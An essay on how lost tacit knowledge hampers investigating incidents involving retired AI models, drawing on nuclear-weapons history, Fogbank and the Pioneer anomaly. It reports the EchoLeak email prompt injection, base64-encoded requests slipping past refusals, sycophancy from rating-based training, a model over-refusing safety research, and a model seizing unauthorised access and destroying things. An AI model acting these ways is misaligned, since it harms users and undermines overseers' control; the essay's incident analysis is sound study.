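# Loss of Tacit Knowledge About Older AI Models and Its Effect on Incident Investigation

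## Tacit knowledge, retired models and what an investigator has to explain

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and in some cases could not write down. Engineers who train large AI models rely on it, as other engineers do. Developers often withdraw a model within two years of releasing it, but complaints and lawsuits can take longer. When somebody blames a model for a harm a year after its withdrawal, an investigator has to explain why the model acted as it did, and part of the explanation may depend on the memories of people who have changed jobs or moved on to newer systems.

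Sam Nelson, aged 19, died in May 2025 after combining drugs and alcohol. A year later, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in California. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the prescription drug Xanax for nausea from kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that they also allege ChatGPT at first refused to answer questions about recreational drugs, but stopped refusing after OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which was three months before the parents sued. Anyone investigating why ChatGPT gave the alleged answers can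 therefore no longer use the model through ChatGPT.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, whose best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from physical skills. A person can ride a bicycle without being able to say how she keeps her balance, or while holding a mistaken theory of it. In Polanyi's explanation, the cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments, which she knows only through what they achieve together. If she switches her attention to the adjustments, she rides worse, much as a player who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi found the same structure in intellectual work. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the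 list until they have practised at the bedside.

He allows that outsiders can sometimes recover part of such knowledge later, since studies of movement identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though never all of them. He also holds that instruction succeeds only because the pupil works out for himself how to get from the teacher's words to the act. A handover note can therefore leave its reader stuck even if it satisfies its writer.

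Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who studied the knowledge of nuclear-weapons designers, define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means" (quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers two very different kinds of knowledge, the kind that people could have written down but didn't and the kind that nobody could write down.

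The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted those situations into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. It is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Carrigan gives a good example, though she does not use Collins's term. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. They eventually found that technicians, lacking an instruction to wear fabric gloves, had assembled the parts with bare hands. A trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a machine spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

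Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society. Collins also uses the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that judgement depends on standards that people share.

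Collins holds that people could in principle write down relational and somatic tacit knowledge, and that they could record the relational kind fairly easily, a bit at a time. He thinks they cannot write down the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". He sees no way to get there by small steps from present knowledge, though he allows that some genius may find a way. This is partly encouraging for an investigator, because much of what a departed engineer knew about a training run was probably relational, and the right question would have brought it out. But Collins also insists that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a person who lacks them. Until someone spells the knowledge out, a newcomer can get it only through contact with somebody who has it, so unrecorded relational knowledge can disappear with its holders, however simple it would have been to write down.

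Collins thought relational tacit knowledge was the less interesting kind for theory. Lynch (2013) devoted a paper to it, *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, arguing that secrets and similar cases show how unclear the border between tacit and explicit knowledge is. That border matters in investigations of companies. A regulator can see neither a file that a laboratory withholds nor an engineer's unrecorded hunch, but the laboratory can copy the file and hand it over. Under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, the file is explicit and only the hunch is tacit. Their definition is more useful to an investigator, because a legal order can compel the laboratory to produce the file.

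### How a language model is made and served

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. In initial training, or pretraining, software runs the model over an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This reduces the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding text) over the collection. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

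A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it first on example conversations written by people or other models, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs or sequences of actions, which engineers call rollouts. A reward signal scores each one, and an algorithm changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

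The reward signal only approximates what the developers want. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of users who rate answers highly when the answers agree with them, so that training on those ratings encourages flattery. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is valuable evidence, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

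Users interact with a model's weights only through a serving stack, which includes the hardware and software that run the model, settings such as how randomly it chooses each token, and filters on its inputs and outputs. The stack also includes the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's words. If the model is an agent, meaning it takes actions such as browsing the web or running programs, additional code called scaffolding connects it to its tools.

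A change in the serving stack can alter a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 an edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users, and the company suspected that its changes to training were the cause. In both cases, users saw a familiar chatbot suddenly start to behave oddly.

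### Deprecated, retired and deleted

Developers withdraw models in stages, but they use different terms for those stages. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which covers the Claude models, describes a deprecated model as one that still works but that the company no longer recommends and has assigned a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Opus 4.1 has the date 5 August 2025 in its technical name, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026. OpenAI calls the final stage "shutdown" and promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal. In ordinary use, the terms are often used interchangeably. For example, OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses both "deprecated" and "retired" for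 the same event.

A developer may also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, remain available through the API until 14 January 2027. Both predate the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so a researcher who queries them is testing different weights under the same product name.

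A developer can retire a model without deleting it, that is, without destroying every copy of its weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which it can offer only for models whose weights it still holds. Without such an arrangement, the public cannot query a retired model even if its weights are preserved. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the weights exist and who may run them.

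### What "why did it do that?" can mean

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes them, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some events of both kinds. Its "critical safety incidents" include certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed. Requiring harm may delay an inquiry until the model has been retired and its builders have left,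 when a near miss could have prompted one while both were still available.

The root cause of an incident is the design or training decision without which the behaviour would not have arisen. People looking for it often treat three questions as one, and the Nelson case helps to separate them. The first is what in the input triggered the behaviour. The answer would lie in the conversation, including what the young man typed, the system prompt, and anything the chatbot had stored from earlier sessions. The second is what computation in the model's weights made that reply more probable than a refusal. The third is what in training produced the tendency, and the answer would lie in the examples, the rewards and the decisions behind them.

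The parents' complaint gives the last kind of answer. According to PPC Land, it cites an instruction in OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use. The instruction is evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but the text alone doesn't show whether it shaped GPT-4o's replies. That depends on how OpenAI's staff turned it into training examples, reward signals or system prompts.

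An investigator can easily mistake what triggers a behaviour for the reason the model behaves that way. Some models comply with a malicious request they would normally refuse if the user first encodes it in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The encoding triggers the behaviour, but it does not explain why the model's training against such requests failed to carry over to encoded text.

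Complete access also doesn't guarantee a single root cause. OpenAI wrote that the changes in its April 2025 update "had looked beneficial individually" but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. If the sycophancy required all of the changes, each one meets the definition of a root cause, because leaving out any of them would have prevented it.

### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues, at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, offer a framework for this kind of sorting. They borrowed from aviation, where accident analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's habits down to a pilot's slip. They divide the causes of an AI agent's incident into three groups.

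System factors are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors vary with each use and include how the user framed the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it came across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, which is a failure of observation, or it might be wrong about what a subscription is and never write the code for recurring charges, which is a failure of understanding. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in output and do not assume a human-like mind behind them.

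The framework was applied to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would give away confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor was the email in the inbox. The system factor was scaffolding that neither caught the instructions nor blocked the disclosure. Outsiders could not determine the cognitive factor from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. A developer would repair those two faults differently.

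The groups do not correspond exactly to the three senses of "why". Contextual factors mostly concern the input, but the system prompt, which is also input, is classed as a system factor. A label such as "understanding failure" describes what went wrong without locating anything in the weights. Root causes in training fall under the system factors, where public information is often poorest. The AI Incident Database classifies the technical cause of one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups as "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues observe that fuller information could show whether, for example, the instructions to the human raters had skewed their feedback. Someone may also have explained such instructions to the raters without writing the explanation down.

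An investigator studying a retired model has four possible sources besides the incident logs. The first is the people who built the model, who may remember what they did and why. The second is the model itself, on which the investigator can run new tests if the weights still exist and someone can run them. The third is the records left from training, such as data, code, settings, reward signals, rollouts, logs and notes. The fourth is published documents, mainly model cards and system cards. Model cards briefly describe a model, its purpose and the tests it went through. System cards are longer reports, mostly about safety tests, that laboratories publish with major models.

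## How design knowledge is lost when the designers retire

Large language models are too recent for anyone to have studied what knowledge is lost by the time their builders retire. Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced this problem since September 1992, when the United States carried out its last nuclear test. Their designers had learned by building devices and exploding them, which their successors could not do.

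Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the central study of this problem in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired designers and supporting computing specialists, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives. They asked how designers worked and what kinds of knowledge they used, then compared the answers with the history of the first atomic bomb and of later national programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearance and did not ask about the features of particular weapons.

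### What written records leave out

Designers still needed tacit knowledge in the late 1980s, even though their work had become routine and some of them found it dull. They had the fastest computers in the world and simulated explosions with programs they called codes, which were 100,000 to a million lines long. Most of the physics in the codes was well established.

The designers still did not trust the codes on their own. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". By another estimate, the codes explained at most 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. The hardest part to predict was boosting, in which fusion gas is injected into an atomic bomb as it starts to explode. Neutrons from the fusion speed up the fission. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb has to ignite a second stage, which may not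 ignite if the boosting falls short. Designers could not study boosting properly in a laboratory, because the fusion begins only once the nuclear explosion is under way.

Bomb designers adjusted their computer codes to fit test results, and considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield, the energy released, came within 25 per cent of it. But the yield is the sum of everything that happened in a very short time, and several different models could produce the same total. Sometimes a code gave the right yield and nobody knew why. One designer pointed out that a model might look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and that designers didn't know which were which. They could not put instruments inside the bomb where they most wanted measurements, because the bomb would then not have worked.

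Designers relied on what they called judgement, an experienced person's sense of what would work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much it mattered that a weapon was cold, old or slightly different from the last one off the production line. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "It's too dynamic." A physicist who joined a laboratory needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside senior designers. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought about seventy.

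Designers also exercised judgement as a group. Senior designers reviewed younger designers' simulations and interpretations of test results, and most ideas never reached a test. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty did. When a senior designer retired, the laboratory therefore lost someone who reviewed other people's designs as well as producing new ones.

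The factories had similar difficulties. To bond metal parts for one cruise-missile warhead, workers had to remove all the oxide from a surface, and no instrument was as good as the human eye at spotting the change from shiny to slightly hazy. Parts were also nicked and scratched during assembly. For each weapon system, the plants sent 150 to 200 reports of these defects a month to Livermore, where designers decided whether each one mattered. One account of production concluded that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

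The records also left out more ordinary details. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, a Wall Street Journal report from around 2000, quotes Donald McCoy, who ran the laboratory's simulation programme, as saying that staff had made many changes under deadline pressure without recording them, and that nobody had updated the drawings. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, since anyone involved could have written it down at the time. An investigator who relied on the drawings would have been studying a weapon that differed from the one in the stockpile, with no sign that anything was missing.

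### Los Alamos and the programmes that followed

Designing the first atomic bombs took more work than some physicists expected. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already had the idea of an atomic bomb and much of the nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought it would be obvious how to make a bomb once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after it opened, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

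Part of the extra work came from a gap in explicit knowledge. Plutonium made in reactors contained an isotope that gave off far more neutrons than anyone had expected. This ruled out the planned design, a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Its staff then had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, detonate dozens of charges almost simultaneously, and mould a metal that had not existed a few years earlier. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, most of the hardest problems were practical ones like these.

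Later programmes provide a better test of whether explicit knowledge is enough for a competent team to build a bomb quickly, because some of them started with an existing design. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy it, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

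Britain had an additional advantage because about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. The project took five years, and the team had to change the design. They never found a way to stop the explosive charges shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

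Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed badly. The first left the tower that held the bomb standing. These failures are only limited evidence that documents alone are not enough, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new material instead of copying a design that worked. Pakistan's case is better evidence, because it took several years to master implosion even though, according to US officials, China had given it a proven design.

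MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to what this history can prove. Most of the programmes had to produce their own uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, so the time they took does not show how hard the design was. As far as is known, every country's first test succeeded, which counts against the idea that only people trained by earlier designers can design a bomb. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the second stage of a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

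They also consider whether their interviewees had a motive to exaggerate. Designers who opposed a test ban had good reason to say that nobody could maintain weapons without tests. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer codes, did not claim that codes were enough. This agreement among people with opposing interests is the best reason to believe the interviews. Their evidence applies mainly to advanced weapons, since few of the interviewees had worked on the simple, error-tolerant designs of the 1940s.

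### What "uninvention" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear. People could still make nuclear weapons afterwards, but they would have to reinvent them, even if they had the old drawings and instructions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi then qualified this conclusion heavily. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not, and this alone would keep them from abandoning the right approach after early failures. They could bring relevant skills from the nuclear power industry or from conventional explosives. Somebody might also find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with stolen material could build one using kitchen mixing bowls, though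 he later put his name to a more cautious assessment. MacKenzie and Spinardi's remaining claim is that relearning tacit skills takes time and effort, which slows a programme down. They compare this to friction. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be uninvented by accident than on purpose. In the accidental case, governments would keep their weapons but stop testing them, and the people who understood the weapons would gradually retire.

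### Who can say whether an old design still works

A weapon changes in storage as its radioactive materials decay, its metals corrode and its explosives degrade. When a factory replaces a part, the original supplier may have closed, or a new safety rule may forbid the original material. Somebody then has to decide whether the altered weapon is still the same in the ways that matter. The drawings give the intended dimensions but may not show how far a part can depart from them before the weapon fails, which the designers had learned from tests.

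The laboratories had already worked without tests for three years, during a voluntary US moratorium that began in 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of it. One designer recalled that people began to believe their calculations, especially the young ones once the "old timers" had gone. When testing resumed, the laboratories checked how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in boosting, affected older weapons. They had severely underestimated the effect, and the finding suddenly put many weapons in doubt.

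This episode is the most useful part of the study for anyone who relies on experts' assurances, because it shows that the laboratories had become more confident as their judgement got worse. The people who would have doubted the codes were no longer there. One participant in a 1993 discussion at Los Alamos feared that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify weapons they had never tested, particularly their own designs.

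In *Representing Time*, the anthropologist McNamara (2002) found the same worry among designers a few years into the test ban. During the Cold War, she explains, the cycle of designing and testing produced weapons, trained newcomers and showed which designers were competent. A senior designer she calls Robert said that weapons designers, unlike lawyers and doctors, had never needed an examination because nuclear tests had served that purpose. He regarded the annual certification that replaced testing as "a paper exercise", and asked who would certify the experts' replacements.

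### Replies to the argument

Some physicists thought the laboratories exaggerated the danger. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, invited the laboratory directors to explain why they needed more tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, she also invited three independent physicists who favoured a ban to argue with them. One was Ray Kidder of Livermore, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed. Kidder had argued since the 1980s that the existing weapons were robust, and that experienced staff could keep them reliable by remaking worn-out parts to the original specifications. The next generation would still have to judge whether a remade part was close enough, but they would need much less expertise than they would to design a new weapon.

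Another reply is that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Dennis's *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, so users now need only training on the machine. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which makes a weapons programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it.

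That estimate is sensible for a government that wants to build a bomb and can keep trying until it succeeds, but less reassuring for someone who has to explain an old bomb. A programme that reinvents a lost skill ends up with a method that works but may differ from the one its predecessors used. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make good stone tools, though nobody can be sure that people in the Stone Age made them the same way.

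McNamara, who later moved to the Sandia weapons laboratory, returned to the subject in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). Nearly fifteen years after the last test, she found the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without testing. She thinks MacKenzie and Spinardi paid too little attention to the community around the designers, which kept its shared identity and sense of purpose after testing ended. In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, proposed a related "transactional" view, in which tacit knowledge lies in people's dealings with one another and with their work, rather than in a fixed stock that each expert takes away when they leave.

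These are good reasons to doubt that a laboratory's knowledge declines in step with its number of veterans. McNamara's evidence, though, is about confidence. Confidence was also high after the moratorium of 1958, and only a nuclear test showed that it was misplaced.

Gusterson was more pessimistic in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), which compared three generations of weapons scientists. The youngest had much better simulations than their teachers had, but they would never have a test to check whether they were right. He called the result "involution", meaning that the work grew more elaborate within a shrinking space.

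### What the laboratories did about it

The laboratories recorded interviews with retired staff. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, videotaped many of them in a programme it ran in the 1990s. The laboratories also spent heavily on simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

Los Alamos went further and set up a three-year course called Titans. According to Fialka, it admitted about a dozen people every two years, all with doctorates in physics or a related science. One of the lecturers was John Richter, who had retired from the laboratory three years earlier and was credited with 42 tests. China's whole programme had carried out 45 by then. Richter had spent the 1960s finding out how to make other people's atomic bomb designs work, usually by testing a change and trying another if it failed. One design with hidden errors worked the first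 two times and failed the next two.

The students had to work out why Richter's changes had succeeded and write the reasons as equations, which was much more ambitious than recording what he remembered. Richter may never have known the reasons, since his method only required him to find a change that worked. He was happy to teach the course but did not believe a computer code could ever contain "all the secrets".

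Mentoring seems to have passed on other things. For *Bridging Divider*, an article in a Los Alamos magazine, Grant (2021) interviewed four women who had worked on the last tests. Joyce Guzik, who joined as a doctoral student in 1987, remembered watching the designer Merri Wood-Schultz oversee the assembly of a device. Guzik learned two things from her that no drawing of the device would have included: an observer should not stand by passively, and a question that sounds stupid may lead an engineer to notice a mistake. Guzik later followed this advice in her own work and now tells younger colleagues similar stories.

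It is hard to say how well these remedies have worked. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, a student paper at the US Air War College, Buffett (2013) judged that neither the working environment nor the data system at Livermore encouraged people to pass on tacit knowledge. Buffett's claim that the government had not yet recognised the loss at all goes too far, since Los Alamos had started its course more than a decade earlier. The remedies may have worked better than this paper suggests, because the laboratories have certified the weapons every year, even though, according to Grant, very few people who had worked directly on tests were still at Los Alamos by 2021.

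Only a nuclear explosion ever showed whether a weapon designer's judgement was good. Wood-Schultz, who moved to measuring uncertainty after the tests ended, told Grant that the new task was much harder. Every small part of a weapon has its own uncertainty, and these uncertainties add up when there is no final test of the whole weapon.

### Fogbank

The best-known failure involved a classified material, code-named Fogbank, rather than a design. Fogbank is used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

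In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the agency in charge of refurbishing nuclear weapons had kept few records of how Y-12 made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone who had experience making it had retired or left. The agency knew the material might cause trouble and had a plan to reduce the risk, but did not carry out the plan properly. The difficulties delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and added nearly $70 million to the cost.

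*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, shows that poor record-keeping was only part of the problem. Engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the product was still not right. They eventually traced the fault to one ingredient. Modern suppliers purified it more thoroughly than their predecessors had, which removed a chemical that Fogbank needed, so Y-12 now adds that chemical deliberately. The earlier workers had depended on it without knowing. Their specification set a maximum for the resulting impurity but no minimum, because they thought of the impurity as something to keep out.

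Better interviews with the Fogbank workers would have saved time on other parts of the process, but they could not have revealed the impurity's role, because nobody knew about it. Polanyi's cyclist cannot say how she balances, but someone can study the movements she makes. Watching the Fogbank workers would not have helped, because the impurity came in with the deliveries and they did nothing in particular about it. A jar of the old ingredient would have been more useful than a complete set of their notes, because a chemist could have compared it with the new one.

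Fogbank also bears on Kidder's proposal to remake old parts to their original specifications. The new Fogbank could meet the old written limits on impurities and still be wrong. But the engineers did solve the problem, and they ended up understanding the material better than the people who first made it. They could do both because they were able to make new batches and examine them.

### How fast organisations forget

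Economists have tried to measure such losses in factories, where there are figures for output and labour. They start from the observation that people build things faster with practice. In the simplest version, a factory's experience is the number of units it has ever built, and it can only grow. To allow for forgetting, economists let some of it fade each month:

stock this month = retained share × last month's stock + new experience

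No one can observe the stock of knowledge directly, so economists estimate the share retained by finding the value that best fits the factory's records of labour or output.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards retained about 75 per cent of their experience from month to month. C. Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner made by Lockheed, and estimated that the company retained about 96 per cent. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose again, which cannot happen if experience only accumulates. Peter Thompson (2007) returned to the Liberty ships with further data and estimated losses of roughly 5 per cent a month, compared with the 25 per cent that Argote and her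 colleagues had found.

Suppose a yard has 100 units of experience and stops work for a year. With a monthly retained share of 0.75, it has 75 units after one month, 56 after two, 42 after three, 18 after six and 3 after twelve. The table compares this with the other two estimates. Its last column shows the stock if the yard keeps a small amount of work going and adds 5 units of new experience each month.

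| Estimate | Retained each month | After 3 months idle | After 6 months idle | After 12 months idle | After 12 months with 5 new units a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 42 | 18 | 3 | 23 |
| Thompson, Liberty ships (approximate) | 0.95 | 86 | 74 | 54 | 100 |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 88 | 78 | 61 | 110 |

If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per ship by a fifth, the first estimate implies that a yard reopening after a year would need about three times as much labour per ship as before, while Thompson's implies about a fifth more. A little continuing work would preserve everything in one case and less than a quarter in the other. Two of these estimates come from the same wartime programme, so it would be unwise to use any one of them as a general rate of forgetting.

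A more basic problem is that these figures measure how efficiently people make something, while an investigator wants to know why it behaves as it does. People can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Y-12's workers made good Fogbank for years without knowing what made it good. A retired engineer may be too slow to work on a production line but still remember why her team chose one alloy over another. The formula also treats forgetting as gradual and units of experience as interchangeable. But if only one person knew the reason for a decision, the organisation loses that knowledge all at once when that person leaves.

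### The Pioneer anomaly

Physicists have sometimes explained a machine's odd behaviour decades after its builders finished with it. NASA launched the probes Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 in 1972 and 1973. As they left the outer solar system, radio tracking showed that both were slowing slightly more than gravity could explain, with an extra acceleration towards the Sun of under a billionth of a metre per second squared. In 1998 a group led by John Anderson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported the acceleration as unexplained, and some physicists wondered whether the law of gravity was wrong.

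Heat was a more mundane possible explanation for the anomaly. Radiated heat carries momentum, so an object that radiates more heat in one direction gets a tiny push in the other. The force equals the surplus power divided by the speed of light. For a probe of about 240 kilograms, the anomaly required a surplus of roughly 60 watts. Each Pioneer's plutonium generators gave off about 2,500 watts of heat at launch, so an imbalance of a few per cent would be enough. Anderson's group had considered heat and judged the effect too small, but they had no detailed model of where the heat went.

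Slava Turyshev, Viktor Toth and colleagues used the original design papers to build a computer model of the Pioneer probes' shape, materials and surfaces, and published their results in 2012 as *Support for the Thermal Origin of the Pioneer Anomaly*. They calculated how much heat each part gave off, using temperatures and electrical readings the probes had radioed back over the years. Each probe's large dish antenna pointed towards Earth, which from that distance is almost the same direction as the Sun. Heat from the equipment behind the dish escaped mostly away from the Sun, and some of the generators' heat bounced off the back of the dish. Both effects pushed the probe towards the Sun.

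The group made a separate estimate, from the radio tracking alone, of how much of each kind of heat would have to turn into thrust to produce the observed motion. The two estimates agreed within their margins of error. About 1 per cent of the heat from the generators and about 40 per cent of the heat from the electrical equipment was enough, and no significant anomaly remained.

They could do this because the probes' routine temperature readings and the project's papers had survived, partly by luck. NASA had not planned to keep the readings for this purpose, but Larry Kellogg, a former member of the Pioneer team, had saved them and copied them to newer media as the old ones went out of use. Many of the papers were close to being thrown away when Turyshev's group became interested in them. The readings were useless without the documents explaining which sensor each number came from and how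 to convert it into a temperature.

The question was easier than the one weapons designers face. The group needed to know what force was acting on the probe, not why its engineers had put the equipment behind the dish. Physicists also understand radiated heat well enough to calculate the force from a drawing and a set of temperatures, without a veteran to tell them which results to trust. The largest remaining uncertainty was exactly how the surface of the paint on the generators had aged after decades in space.

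## What goes unwritten when a language model is trained

Turyshev's group could model the Pioneer probes because the engineers had left design papers. Nobody designs the inside of a language model that way. Training sets the weights, and the nearest thing to a design is the choices people made about data, rewards and settings. The training code and data record much of what they chose, but their reasons may remain only in someone's memory, a chat thread or a private notebook.

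### What tends to stay out of the files

Anthropic has published long accounts of how it trained and tested recent Claude models, and they give a good idea of what training files can leave out. The examples below are known only because Anthropic eventually wrote them down.

Training data doesn't show why developers dropped a source or used less of it. For example, Claude models had been refusing legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets on how agents should behave safely, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Staff corrected the imbalance without adding any data about safety research. An investigator comparing the old and new data would see that the mixture had changed, but not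 that the refusals were the reason.

The purpose of a reward signal can be just as hard to recover. When Anthropic's staff first tried Mythos Preview in their own work, it sometimes gave itself access it had not been granted, or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic responded with new reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with their own scoring) that penalise this behaviour but give no reward for finishing the task. Anthropic left that reward out on purpose, because it could have taught the model to do the same things more covertly, but someone reading the code later might take the omission for an oversight.

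Anthropic added these environments after the pilot had begun, so someone with only the final list would not know that the model did part of its training without them.

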